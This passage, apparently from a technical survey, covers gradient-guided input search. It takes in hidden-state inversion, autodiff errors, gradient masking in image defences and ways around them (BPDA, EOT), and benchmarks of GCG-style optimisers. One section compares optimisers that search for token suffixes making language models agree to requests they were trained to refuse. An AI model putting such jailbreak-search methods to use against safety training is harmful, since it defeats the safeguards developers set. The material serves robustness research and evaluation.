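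Recovering a text from its hidden states has a single right answer, because earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, no two token sequences give a model like GPT-2 the same hidden states. The search can also find the tokens one at a time, fixing each before going on to the next, because the hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. For a ten-token text, this means searching 50,257 possibilities at each step instead of 50,257¹⁰ all at once.

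At each position, the method works like this:

1. Start with a free vector in place of the unknown token's embedding.
2. Adjust it with Adam, for at most K steps, to reduce the squared difference between the hidden state it produces and the true one.
3. Find the C tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the final vector.
4. Run the model on these tokens in order of distance, and commit to the first one that reproduces the true hidden state. If none does, commit to the nearest.

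The method never snaps the vector to a token during step 2, and it never revises a token after committing to it. Słowikowski and Majewski tested three settings on ten-token texts, mostly from C4, a large collection of web pages:

| Setting | Steps K | Candidates C | Texts tested | Recovered exactly | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, C4 | 600 | 100 | 100 | 35.0% | 9.7 |
| Fast, Wikipedia | 600 | 100 | 100 | 10.0% | 11.1 |
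| Baseline, C4 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 66.9% | 15.4 |
| High-accuracy, C4 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 97.5% | 27.5 |

The success rates for single tokens are higher than these figures, because one wrong token makes the whole text count as a failure. If errors were equally likely at every position, 66.9% for ten tokens would mean about 96% for each token, and 97.5% would mean 99.7%.

Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the rise from 66.9% to 97.5% to the wider choice of candidates, but the high-accuracy setting also doubled the number of steps. In a separate test, 2,000 steps with only 2,000 candidates recovered about 84% of texts, which suggests that a little over half of the improvement came from the extra steps.

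The gradient clearly brought the vector to the right region, but forward passes had to find the token among ten thousand candidates, a fifth of the vocabulary. Random lists of that size would contain the right token a fifth of the time, and all ten tokens of a text about once in ten million attempts. Trying the entire vocabulary would always include the right token and would take at most 50,257 forward passes per token. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, that is only about three times what the high-accuracy setting uses in its worst case.

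Some failures were the kind to expect when a search relaxes discrete tokens into continuous vectors. The free vector reproduced the hidden state almost perfectly, but the method still chose the wrong token. Two points in embedding space can have nearly the same effect even when only one is close to the right token. These failures don't contradict the proof that different texts give different hidden states, because the proof covers only sequences of tokens, not the vectors between them.

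The wrong tokens were mostly common ones, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of frequent words are crowded together, so a small error in the vector is enough to produce a neighbouring token instead. This is plausible, but their counts are weaker evidence than they look. They report that 417 of 542 failures involved tokens that begin with a space, but so do most tokens in ordinary English text, and "the" would appear often in any list of tokens. A failure rate for each kind of token would settle the question.

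They also compared their method with SIPIT, Nikolaou and colleagues' own algorithm, which projects to a real token at every step, tests it, and rules it out if it fails. On the same 100 texts, SIPIT recovered every one at 0.65 seconds per token, while the baseline recovered 73% at 17.8 seconds and the high-accuracy setting 96% at 30.6 seconds. Frequent projection was therefore both faster and more accurate at finding the text. But committing once gives a clearer view of the search, since one can watch the right token rise in the ranking as the vector moves.

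With both methods, users can check whether the recovery failed. A correct token reproduces the true hidden state to within rounding error, while a wrong one leaves a visible difference that spreads to every later position. By the end of a text, the accumulated error of failed recoveries was about ten billion times that of successful ones. Most searches can't be checked this way because the highest possible J is unknown.

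#### Searching over activations directly

A researcher can also search over the model's internal activations instead of its input, looking for a vector that produces the behaviour. This avoids discrete tokens, so the problem is smooth, and there are fewer layers to differentiate through. But it has the same weakness as searching over free embeddings. Texts of at most ten tokens can produce only finitely many internal states, while the search covers a continuous space, so it will almost always end at a vector that no text of that length produces exactly.

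Nikolaou and colleagues proved that at most one token sequence matches a given set of hidden states. That doesn't help here, because usually no sequence matches a vector produced by a search. Słowikowski and Majewski inverted hidden states that came from real texts, so a matching sequence always existed.

An exact match may not be necessary, since a text whose activations come close could produce the same behaviour. But checking whether a text comes close requires finding it and running the network on it. If the search changes the activation at one position and leaves the rest alone, the resulting combination may also be impossible, even if each part of it occurs in some text, because the same tokens determine the activations at many positions and layers together.

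### Turning tokens back into text

A search restricted to real tokens can still return a sequence that no one can enter as text. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, always splits a given string in the same way, but many token sequences can spell the same string. Suppose the vocabulary contains "free", "dom" and "freedom", and the search finds the sequence "free", "dom". If someone types the resulting text, "freedom", the tokeniser encodes it as one token. The model then receives one different embedding in place of the original two, every later token appears one position earlier, and J may change.

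Spaces cause similar trouble. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with and without a space in front, and the two look identical in print. Christian and colleagues' ranking lists "love" twice, with scores of 4.34 and 4.31. That difference is small, but the choice of token may matter more in a search that relies on one exact token. Christian and colleagues also warn that some of their printed strings may not match the tokens the search found, because typesetting altered spaces and characters from other alphabets.

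Some tokens don't correspond to ordinary text. Two of the lowest-scoring answers in the reward-model study contain the control token that marks the beginning of a text. Software that passes a user's text to a model usually prevents typed characters from becoming control tokens, so only someone who can supply token numbers directly can enter those answers.

The remedy is to write each candidate out as a string, tokenise the string again, and discard the candidate if the tokens have changed. Doing this before the forward passes in step 5 of GCG avoids computing scores for candidates that would be discarded. The string should include the fixed text on either side, because the last token of the found text can merge with the first characters after it. For a relaxation that projects at the end, the check has to come after the projection, and the reported score should be J for the tokens that the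 tokeniser returns.

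## Checking whether the gradient is correct and useful

Every search described so far relies on the gradient that the software returns. That gradient can be wrong, meaning it isn't the actual derivative, or correct but useless, meaning that following it doesn't lead to a better input. A stalled search looks much the same in both cases, but fixing a wrong gradient requires changing the code, while a useless one requires a different objective or search method.

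### Wrong derivatives at kinks

Programs such as PyTorch and TensorFlow compute derivatives by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to one operation at a time. Both programs use 0 for ReLU's missing derivative at zero. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, show how this can go wrong with the function

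f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

which is a roundabout way of writing x. At x = 3 it is 3 − 0, and at x = −3 it is 0 − 3. Its slope is therefore 1 everywhere, including at zero. The chain rule gives the slope as ReLU′(x) + ReLU′(−x):

| x | ReLU′(x) | ReLU′(−x) | Software's answer | True derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two kinks cancel in f, but the software differentiates each ReLU separately and misses the cancellation.

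A different convention would not solve the problem, because no single value for ReLU's derivative at zero works in every case. If the software used a value s, it would return 2s for this function, which is correct only if s is ½. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(ReLU(x)), which is zero everywhere, it would return s − s², which is correct only if s is 0 or 1.

The computed gradient can also be wrong where the function really has a kink. ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(−x) has a slope of ½ to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so any value from ½ to 1 would be reasonable at zero, but the software returns 0. The review *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (2025) warns that errors like these can occur in any function that contains an operation with a kink.

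### What the proofs cover

*On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2020) found gaps in the usual argument that kinks are too rare to matter. For example, if one operation turns every input into ½ and the next computes ReLU(y − ½) + ½, every input lands on the second operation's only kink. The convention does no harm here because the output is constant. But the paper also constructs two continuous functions, each differentiable almost everywhere, whose composition has no derivative on half of its input range.

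Such functions are far stranger than a neural network. For a large class of ordinary functions, including nearly all those used in deep learning, the same paper proves that the software's derivative is correct at almost every input. A function in this class divides its inputs into pieces, with an analytic formula for each piece and analytic equations for the boundaries between them. (Analytic means equal to a power series near each point.) For these functions, the software returns the derivative of a formula that gives the correct value at the current input, but the formula's slope there can be wrong. In the ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) example, the software treats both ReLUs as the constant 0 at x = 0, which gives the right value but the wrong slope. An input drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of hitting such an error.

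Computers, however, store only finitely many numbers, and any finite set of points has zero probability in a continuous range. The software could therefore be wrong at every number a computer can store without contradicting the 2020 theorem. Lee, Park and Aiken give a program that computes x plus a constant, but for which the software returns a wrong slope at every one of these numbers. The programmer can choose the value of that wrong slope.

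They then prove that ordinary networks behave much better. If every neuron has its own bias, a trainable number added to its input, the software returns the true derivative wherever the network has one. The network may still lack a derivative for some settings of its parameters. As a fraction of all the settings a computer can store, these are at most the number of kinks in the activation functions divided by the number of values each parameter can take. For a million ReLUs and 32-bit numbers, that is about 0.02%. A 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values, so the bound for the same network exceeds 100% and is uninformative. Convolutional layers usually share each bias among many outputs, so the strongest result doesn't cover them, although a similar bound does.

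All of these 2023 results concern derivatives with respect to the parameters, with the input fixed. The proof relies on the fact that once the other parameters are set, at most one value of a neuron's bias puts it exactly on its kink. An input search can't change the biases, so the guarantee doesn't carry over. Take the network

J = ReLU(x + b₁) − ReLU(−x + b₂)

with both biases equal to zero. Each neuron has its own bias, as the theorem requires. At x = 0, J has a kink with respect to the biases, so the theorem makes no promise of a true derivative there. With respect to x, however, J is a straight line with a slope of 1, and the software returns 0.

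The 2020 theorem covers inputs, but real inputs don't come from a continuous range. The background of a handwritten digit is often zero, and so is every pixel of a black starting image. Projection also sets negative colour values to zero. A neuron without a bias that receives only zeros is exactly at its kink. In a ReLU network with no biases, a search that starts from a black image has a gradient of zero and never moves.

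Max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several neighbouring values, have kinks wherever two values tie for largest, as when four inactive ReLUs all output zero. Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, distinguishes errors that would occur even in exact arithmetic from those caused only by rounding, and finds that higher precision reduces max-pooling's influence on the result.

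These errors are usually minor, because one neuron contributes little to the gradient of a large network. Adding a tiny random amount to every input value moves the search off most kinks.

### Derivatives with missing parts

The software can also leave out part of a derivative without any warning. One example comes from purification, a defence that cleans an image before classifying it. Some purifiers clean the image by running their own gradient search. A single step of that inner search changes z to z − ηR′(z), where R is the purifier's loss and η its step size. The derivative of the result with respect to z is

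1 − ηR″(z)

With η = 0.5 and R″(z) = 3, this is −0.5. *TARO* (2026) points out that the software by default treats the inner gradient R′(z) as a constant. It then returns 1, which has the wrong sign and the wrong size. The researcher has to set an option that keeps the inner gradient differentiable.

Jumps cause similar omissions. ReLU's slope jumps at zero, which matters when the objective itself contains a slope, as in some networks that solve physics equations. *On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning* (2025) shows that automatic differentiation leaves the effect of this jump out of the gradient, as if the slope were continuous. The paper checked this explanation by training a network with finite differences instead of automatic differentiation.

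### Correct gradients that lead nowhere

Even a correct gradient may not help a search. In gradient masking, inputs that produce the behaviour exist, but the model's gradients do not lead to them. Gradient masking has several causes.

Flat regions and saturated probabilities, as in the earlier examples, leave a search with little or no gradient to follow.

Rounding inside the model makes its output change in steps. Suppose a model rounds its input to the nearest 0.1 and then squares it. At x = 0.32, J is 0.3² = 0.09. A tiny change to x leaves J the same, so the derivative is exactly zero, and the software correctly returns zero. But at x = 0.36 the input rounds to 0.4 and J is 0.16, so the correct gradient doesn't show that a larger change to x would increase J.

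When a model is random, each gradient describes only one run. Suppose one component of the gradient is normally distributed across runs, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. A single run then gives the right sign only 58% of the time. Averaging over 25 runs raises this to 84%, and over 100 runs to 98%.

In long computations, the chain rule multiplies many derivatives together. Multiplying a derivative by 0.9 a hundred times shrinks it to about 0.00003 of its original size, while multiplying it by 1.1 a hundred times enlarges it almost 14,000-fold.

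A gradient of ordinary size can also point the wrong way for all but very short steps. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, plotted the loss of several image classifiers along the gradient. In networks with masked gradients, the loss rose sharply close to the image and then quickly fell. One of these networks had been trained on images altered by a single signed step of up to 16/255. Such a step raised its accuracy from 71% to 88.5%, but a search of 25 steps with the same limit reduced it to 0%. Training against one-step changes was enough to make the first gradient misleading, even though nobody had designed the network to block gradients.

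### A ballot classifier whose gradients round to zero

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot, then searched for small changes to the image that would reverse the decision. The networks had no defence against such changes, but for one small network, ResNet-20, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step for all 1,000 clear images they tried, 500 filled and 500 blank.

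The search was meant to raise the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct label. The gradient of this loss contains the probability of the wrong label as a factor. For one image, the logits were 49.2 for the correct label and −48.6 for the wrong one, which gives the wrong label a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. The smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision is about 10⁻³⁸, and the calculation returned zero. The backward pass multiplies by this factor, so the whole gradient became zero. A similar-looking image had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, and its gradient was nonzero. The true derivative was nonzero for both images, so the error came from rounding in the software.

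Mahmood and colleagues replaced the loss with the difference between the two logits, which doesn't saturate, and ran the search again. The table gives the percentage of images that the network still classified correctly:

| Network and training images | What the search used | Limit 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, with ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
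| | Logit difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-20, clear marks only | Cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Logit difference | 100 | 99.5 | 50.0 | 0 |
| VGG-16, with ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 100 | 49.2 | 0 | 45.3 |
| | Logit difference | 100 | 49.5 | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand column shows the problem. Its limit of 255/255 allows any image at all, so a working search should succeed every time, for example by turning a blank bubble into a filled one. Accuracy also rose in places as the limit grew, which should not happen, because every change allowed under a smaller limit is also allowed under a larger one.

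The rows for clear marks show that the same network can have both masking and real resistance. Searching with cross-entropy gave a false result at large limits, but with changes of 4/255, the repaired search also failed to fool this network.

Mahmood and colleagues believe they were the first to observe this in networks without a defence. They think bubble classifiers from other developers are likely to have the same problem, because it comes from the number format. 64-bit numbers can represent magnitudes down to about 10⁻³⁰⁸, so they would probably preserve these gradients, but the researchers didn't test this.

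### The defences that fell in 2018

Most of what researchers know about gradient masking comes from failed attempts to protect image classifiers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference. Their developers had claimed that the defences worked even against someone with full access to the network, but had not proved it mathematically. Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, which is gradient masking that results from the design of the defence. They divide it into three kinds:

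- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because of a non-differentiable operation or numerical instability.
- Stochastic gradients vary because the defence makes random choices each time it runs.
- Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a defence that runs a network many times in a row.

New attacks broke six of the seven completely, by Athalye and colleagues' standard, and one partially. These are four of the six:

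| Defence | What masked the gradient | Accuracy under the developers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Converting each colour value to a row of 0s and 1s | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Non-differentiable image processing, partly random | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random choices | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | A long purification process | 46% | 9% |

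The attack on Defense-GAN succeeded only partly, as the defence still classified 55% of images correctly. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both trained the network on adversarial examples, and their developers' claims held up. The stronger one, Madry and colleagues' method, kept 47% accuracy when the attack could change each colour value by up to 0.031, the same limit as for thermometer encoding.

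#### Differentiating a stand-in

The general remedy for a blocked operation is to run it normally in the forward pass but differentiate a smooth stand-in for it in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. If a defence applies a blocked operation g before the classifier f, and g changes the image only slightly, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The gradient is then

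∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(y), computed at y = g(x)

In the rounding example, f is the square and g rounds to the nearest 0.1. At x = 0.32, the stand-in gradient is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, which correctly indicates that raising x will help. A step of 0.02 takes x to 0.34, where the rounded value is still 0.3, but a second step takes it to 0.36 and J rises to 0.16. The search must keep the unrounded x between steps so that small steps add up. The straight-through version of the Gumbel-softmax relaxation uses the same idea.

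The real operation must stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both passes, the attack was many times weaker against one defence and failed completely against another, because the search had optimised inputs for a different model from the one under test.

Thermometer encoding needed a different stand-in. With ten levels, the encoding turns the colour value 0.66 into 1111110000, because 0.66 exceeds six of the ten thresholds. The stand-in replaces each jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual rise. The developers had combined their encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. The new attack reduced this to 30%, which is lower than the accuracy of Madry and colleagues' adversarial training without the encoding.

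To attack defences that use randomness, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over several runs at each step, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). The random-resizing defence's developers had said it was computationally impossible to attack more of its random choices at once. EOT reduced the defence's accuracy to zero, even when an altered image counted as a success only if it fooled the classifier all ten times it was tested.

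When the gradient vanishes or explodes in an inner search, changing the variable can help. The researcher writes the image as h(z), where h produces only images that the inner search would leave unchanged, and searches over z. The gradient then doesn't have to pass through the inner search. Against Defense-GAN, this produced images that would defeat a perfect version of the defence, but the actual defence altered them because its inner search was imperfect. A second attack, which used a stand-in, partly succeeded against the actual defence.

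### Where stand-ins and averaging stop working

A stand-in is useful only if it resembles the operation it replaces. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares several purifiers on unaltered images. Blurring and JPEG compression change an image little, so the identity function is a good stand-in for them. Diffusion purifiers, which add noise and then use a generative model to remove it, make larger structured changes even to unaltered images. For these, the identity function gives a poor gradient and the attack is much less effective.

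Researchers can instead train a second network to imitate the blocked operation. *Keep It Real* (2025) used such stand-ins to test defences that compress an image and reconstruct it. The Hyperprior defence resisted attacks that used its true gradients but failed against attacks that used a stand-in's gradients or none at all. This is a classic case of gradient masking. For a second defence, the true gradients gave the best attack or came close, so its robustness was not just masking. But at a perturbation limit of 16/255, the stand-in sometimes did better. The paper suggests that such heavily altered images are unlike the ones the defence was built for, which makes its true gradients less useful.

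A wrong gradient can go unnoticed for a long time, as it did in tests of diffusion purifiers. The original test of DiffPure, a well-known purifier, used an approximate gradient because the exact one needed too much memory. According to *ADBM* (2024), later work found this approximation flawed. One replacement still didn't compute the full gradient. Another did, by recomputing intermediate values instead of storing them, but used too few steps or random samples. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) then traced the purifiers' apparent robustness to flaws in how earlier attacks computed the backward pass. The tests had also purified each altered image only once, but purification is random, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the purifier failed.

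Averaging can also fail, because gradients from different runs can cancel. Suppose half of the runs have the gradient (1, 0.1) and half have (−1, 0.1). Following the average, (0, 0.1), barely helps with either group, while following only the first group's gradient could fool the model half the time. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes this dilemma for diffusion purifiers and concentrates its attack on the runs that are easiest to fool.

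### Warning signs, and a defence that shows none of them

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a search is suffering from masked gradients:

1. A single step does better than many steps.
2. A search without gradients does better than one with them.
3. A search with no limit on the change still fails on some inputs.
4. Random sampling within the limit, with 100,000 samples or more, finds successes that the gradient search missed.
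5. Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

Each sign is good evidence of a problem. The ballot classifiers showed the third and fifth signs. Thermometer encoding had shown the second in its developers' own results, where altered images made for a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while their gradient attack reduced it only to 80%.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not catch every case, but other researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that gradients were sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample, a defence that adds a learned amount of random noise to a network's weights or activations. According to the paper that introduced it, the defence showed none of the five signs.

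They trained ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise, and allowed changes of up to 4/255. The network classified 50.9% of altered images correctly without noise and 60.6% with noise in each layer's weights. But when the search averaged its gradients over 25 random draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without noise. All five versions of the noise they tested on this network did worse than no noise when the many-step search used averaged gradients. A vision transformer gave the same result with smaller differences.

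Gomes's measurements also show that a gradient search can pass some checks and still overestimate a defence's accuracy. A defence called Feature Scatter kept 67.5% accuracy against a many-step gradient search at 8/255, and 67% against a gradient-free one. A search without a limit reduced its accuracy to 0%, as it should. But AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of several attacks, reduced it to 39% at the original limit. The main clue was the large gap between that 39% and the 71.5% left by a single gradient step.

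Researchers still use the five checks as a test of soundness. *MPD-SGR* (2025), which proposes a defence for networks whose neurons communicate in discrete spikes, applies them and concludes that the defence does not obfuscate gradients. The counterexample shows that passing the checks doesn't rule out obfuscation.

### An order for the checks

The following order starts with the checks that take the least computation and separates errors in the code from failures of the search.

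1. Compare the gradient with finite differences. For a direction v of length 1 and a small step h, the slope (J(x + hv) − J(x − hv)) / 2h should be close to ∇J(x) · v. If the model is random, both evaluations must use the same random numbers. The direction of the gradient itself is a better choice for v than a random one. *DRIFT* (2025), for example, tested a defended vision transformer in ten random directions per image and reported mismatches mostly between 0.001 and 0.01. The median gradient had a length of 1.67. In a random direction, a gradient of that length has a typical slope of only about 0.004 for a 224 × 224 colour image. If the mismatches are absolute differences, they are therefore about as large as the slopes they were meant to check. Agreement would also show only that the gradient is correct, whereas *DRIFT* takes it as evidence against masking.

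2. Vary the step size h, for example from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁵. If h is too large, the slope averages over kinks and curves. If it is too small, rounding dominates. Near J = 10, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 10⁻⁶ apart, which can change the estimated slope by 0.005 at h = 10⁻⁴ and by 0.5 at h = 10⁻⁶. Between these extremes, the estimate should be stable and match the gradient. A staircase gives a different pattern. In the rounding example at x = 0.32, h = 0.001 gives a slope of 0, which agrees with the software, but h = 0.1 gives 0.6. The derivative is correct and useless, and a stand-in should help. The ballot classifiers would pass this check on the cross-entropy loss, because the loss itself also rounds to zero at both points. Checking the logits as well, or repeating the calculation in 64 bits, would reveal the error.

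3. Lift the constraint. For an image, let every colour value take any allowed value. For text, let the embeddings move freely. The search should now succeed on every input. If it doesn't, the search is at fault, and its failures under the original limit say little about the model.

4. Add steps and restarts. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how long the search took to level off. A large gap between one step and many, as in Gomes's network with 88.5% and 0%, means that the first gradient is misleading and only the longer search is informative.

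5. Average over randomness. Compute each gradient from 1, 5, 25 and then 100 random draws, until the success rate over repeated runs stops rising. If averaging makes the search worse, gradients from different draws may be cancelling, and the search should concentrate on the draws that are easiest to change.

6. Run a gradient-free search with the same objective and limits. If it finds inputs that the gradient search missed, the gradient is misleading or the gradient search has a fault. If it finds nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because the gradient-free search may simply be too weak. Gomes tested a defence called Adversarial Interpolation with a gradient-free method that estimates slopes from random pairs of inputs. It left the network with 73% accuracy, about the same as the many-step gradient search. AutoAttack reduced it to 39%.

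## Comparing gradient-guided with gradient-free search on language models

For an image classifier, one backward pass replaces about 150,000 forward passes. In most text searches, the gradient only shortlists token swaps, and forward passes choose among them. A typical GCG step tests 512 candidates with one forward pass each, and computes the gradient with one more forward pass and one backward pass. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, the gradient accounts for about 0.6% of the step. Leaving it out saves almost no compute, so the gradient's value depends on how much better its shortlist is than a random list of tokens.

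The shortlist matters most when the search tests few candidates. Suppose 1 in 1,000 random swaps raises the objective, compared with 1 in 100 shortlisted swaps. With 32 candidates per step, the chance of finding at least one improvement is 28% with the shortlist and 3% without it. With 512 candidates, the chances are 99% and 40%. A gradient-free search can therefore partly make up for its disadvantage by testing more swaps.

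### Searching for text that excites a latent

Cardoso and colleagues compared four search methods on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The targets were 486 latents, 81 from each of six layers. A latent is a direction in the model's activations that tends to respond to one pattern, such as a word or a topic. A sparse autoencoder found these directions by learning to rebuild the activations from a few of them at a time. The objective was the latent's activation at the last token of a short text, usually ten tokens long.

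GCG improved six texts in parallel and took the best one as its result. BEAST, a beam search, used no gradients. It built texts from left to right by adding tokens to which the model assigned high probability, and kept the 128 best texts at each step. EPO, an adaptation of GCG by Thompson and colleagues, also rewarded fluency. ADAPT, the new method, started with a beam search and then chose at random between gradient-guided swaps and swaps drawn from the model's predictions. It also kept three groups of texts separate, so that variants of one early success could not replace all the others.

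The table compares the methods in pairs, with the more successful one first:

| Method | Compared with | Latents on which it reached the higher activation |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | BEAST | 84.0% |
| ADAPT | EPO | 78.6% |
| ADAPT | GCG | 70.4% |
| GCG | EPO | 63.2% |
| GCG | BEAST | 56.4% |
| BEAST | EPO | 50.2% |

GCG was only slightly ahead of BEAST overall. Its lead came from the early layers, and BEAST did a little better in the last ones. GCG may lose its lead there because the gradient for a late latent passes through more nonlinear layers, which makes the linear approximation less reliable for a change as large as a token swap. Cardoso and colleagues did not test this explanation. The two methods also often failed on different latents. ADAPT matched or beat the other methods in every layer.

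ADAPT's success doesn't show how much the gradient contributed, because ADAPT changed the starting texts, the swaps and the selection rule at once. The study included no version of ADAPT without gradient-guided swaps. EPO's low score is partly due to the setup. GCG had six independent attempts, while EPO's six texts competed with one another and tended to become variants of the same text. EPO also trades some activation for fluency, which the comparison didn't count.

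Each of these searches lasted only about 80 seconds, because every latent needs a separate search. GCG tested 32 swaps at each of 50 steps, or 1,600 per starting text. With its original settings of 512 candidates and 500 steps, it would have tested 256,000.

#### How well the gradient ranks swaps

Cardoso and colleagues then checked the shortlist itself on 50 of the latents. They revisited saved GCG runs and generated new swaps from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest. Swaps that raised the activation were spread almost evenly over these ranks, but those near the top accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain.

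This result is weaker evidence against the gradient's usefulness than it sounds, because Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even the token ranked 1,024th is in the top 0.4%. When the researchers drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, more of the improvements came from tokens that the gradient ranked highly. The gradient therefore seems better at finding a promising group of tokens than at ranking them within that group. This supports GCG's practice of sampling swaps from the shortlist and testing them instead of taking the top-ranked one.

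The shortlist also leaves out useful tokens. When the researchers drew swaps from the model's own predictions, many of the swaps that helped had very low gradient ranks, and most of these were punctuation or formatting tokens. Language models predict punctuation often, so these tokens may be common among the improvements partly because the researchers tried them often. Even so, GCG would never have tested these swaps, which is a good reason to combine the gradient with another source of candidates.

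#### Luck, starting texts and fluency

Two GCG runs can reach very different activations even if they start from the same text, because GCG draws its candidates at random. Cardoso and colleagues tested this on 50 latents from the last three of their six layers, with more weight on difficult ones. They ran GCG three times from each of two starting texts. The median gap between the best and worst run from the same start was 0.20, where 1 is the latent's highest activation in a large collection of text.

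The starting text also affected the outcome. Starting from a text written by a language model led to a higher activation than starting from a string of random tokens in 62% of comparisons. The researchers had picked these two texts because they were the best and worst of six in the main experiment, and one text of each kind is too few to show that fluent starts are generally better.

Thompson and colleagues found an even wider spread when they ran EPO 60 times from different random starts. Their target was a neuron in Pythia-12B, an open research model, that responds to phrases such as "for example". The highest activation per run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so comparing one run of each method gives very little evidence about which is better.

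Cardoso and colleagues found no benefit from adding a penalty for unnatural text to GCG, though such a penalty might be expected to keep the search from getting stuck in regions of gibberish. They tried four strengths, and the stronger penalties lowered the activations. Three raters, one of whom co-wrote the study, also scored how easy the texts for 60 latents were to interpret, from 1 for no discernible pattern to 5 for an obvious pattern that matched known examples. They saw the methods in random order. GCG's texts scored about the same with a moderate penalty as without one, while ADAPT's scored significantly higher.

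For GCG, the ratings correlated with activation at 0.645, so texts that activated a latent more strongly were usually easier to interpret, even when they weren't fluent. The raters agreed moderately with each other, and they relied on explanations of the latents the researchers had written. The null result covers only a constant fluency penalty on GCG. A better-timed penalty might still help, and ADAPT itself applies one late in the search.

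### Fourteen optimisers at equal compute

Ben-Tov and Sharif used their TROPT framework to compare 14 search methods, or optimisers, on four open models with 8 to 26 billion parameters. Each search looked for 20 tokens that would make the model likely to give a fixed reply agreeing to a request that its developers had trained it to refuse. Fifteen requests and three random seeds gave 45 tasks per model, or 180 in total. Each run could use up to 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, roughly as many as one GCG run with the original settings. Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the optimisers from 1 to 14 on each task by the best objective value each one reached.

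These four did best or are most useful for judging the gradient:

| Optimiser | Source of the candidate swaps | Candidates per step | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Gradient, with small changes to GCG's sampling | 128 | About 3 |
| MAC | Gradient, averaged with those of earlier steps | 256 | About 3.5 |
| GCG | Gradient | 512 | About 4.5 |
| RAL | Random numbers in place of PAL's gradient | 32 | About 5 |

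Two optimisers differed significantly if their average ranks were more than 1.48 apart. GCG, the standard gradient-guided search, and RAL, which uses no gradient, were about 0.5 apart, so the benchmark showed no significant difference between them. RAL also has PAL's other changes, which GCG lacks, so this result does not show that the gradient is useless. In the closest matched comparison, between RAL and PAL, the gradient significantly improved the average rank, by about two places.

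The gap between PAL and RAL means that someone who has the weights should normally use the gradient. The gap between GCG and RAL is small, so someone without gradients can do about as well as GCG, a common default, if the rest of the search is well designed. PAL's lead of about 1.5 places over GCG was also significant, and it came entirely from choices other than whether to use a gradient, so those choices made nearly as much difference as the gradient did.

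PAL and RAL are not matched exactly. If a backward pass again counts as two forward passes, a PAL step takes about as much computation as 131 forward passes, and a RAL step as much as 32. RAL could therefore take about four times as many steps, but it chose from fewer candidates at each one, and this difference could have helped or hurt it. Running RAL with 128 candidates, or PAL with 32, would give a cleaner estimate of what the gradient adds.

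HotFlip, which also uses gradients, came last by a significant margin. It makes the swap with the best predicted effect without testing it. RAL, which tests random swaps without predicting their effects, came close to GCG. On this task, testing candidates mattered more than predicting which ones would work. Two continuous relaxations also ranked well below GCG.

#### How far the ranking generalises

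Average ranks don't measure the size of an advantage, and they depend on which other methods are in the comparison. When Ben-Tov and Sharif added a combination of PAL and MAC, PAL's average rank changed from about 3 to 3.49, although its results hadn't changed. The combination ranked first, at 3.26, but the difference from PAL and MAC was too small to be significant.

The main comparison covered only one kind of task, but a second task, using embedding models, gave similar results. These models turn a whole text into a single vector so that a search engine can find related passages. The optimisers had to find 30 tokens that moved a passage's vector towards those of chosen queries. PAL, MAC and GCG led again, with average ranks of 2.31, 2.48 and 3.14, and the optimisers' average ranks on the two tasks correlated at 0.94. Neither task required fluent text or targeted a single latent, so the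 results may not carry over to tasks that do.

Each optimiser also used one configuration for all four language models, usually taken from its original paper, so better tuning could change a method's rank. To save compute, QCG, another gradient-free method, tested 1,024 candidates per step instead of its original 8,192.

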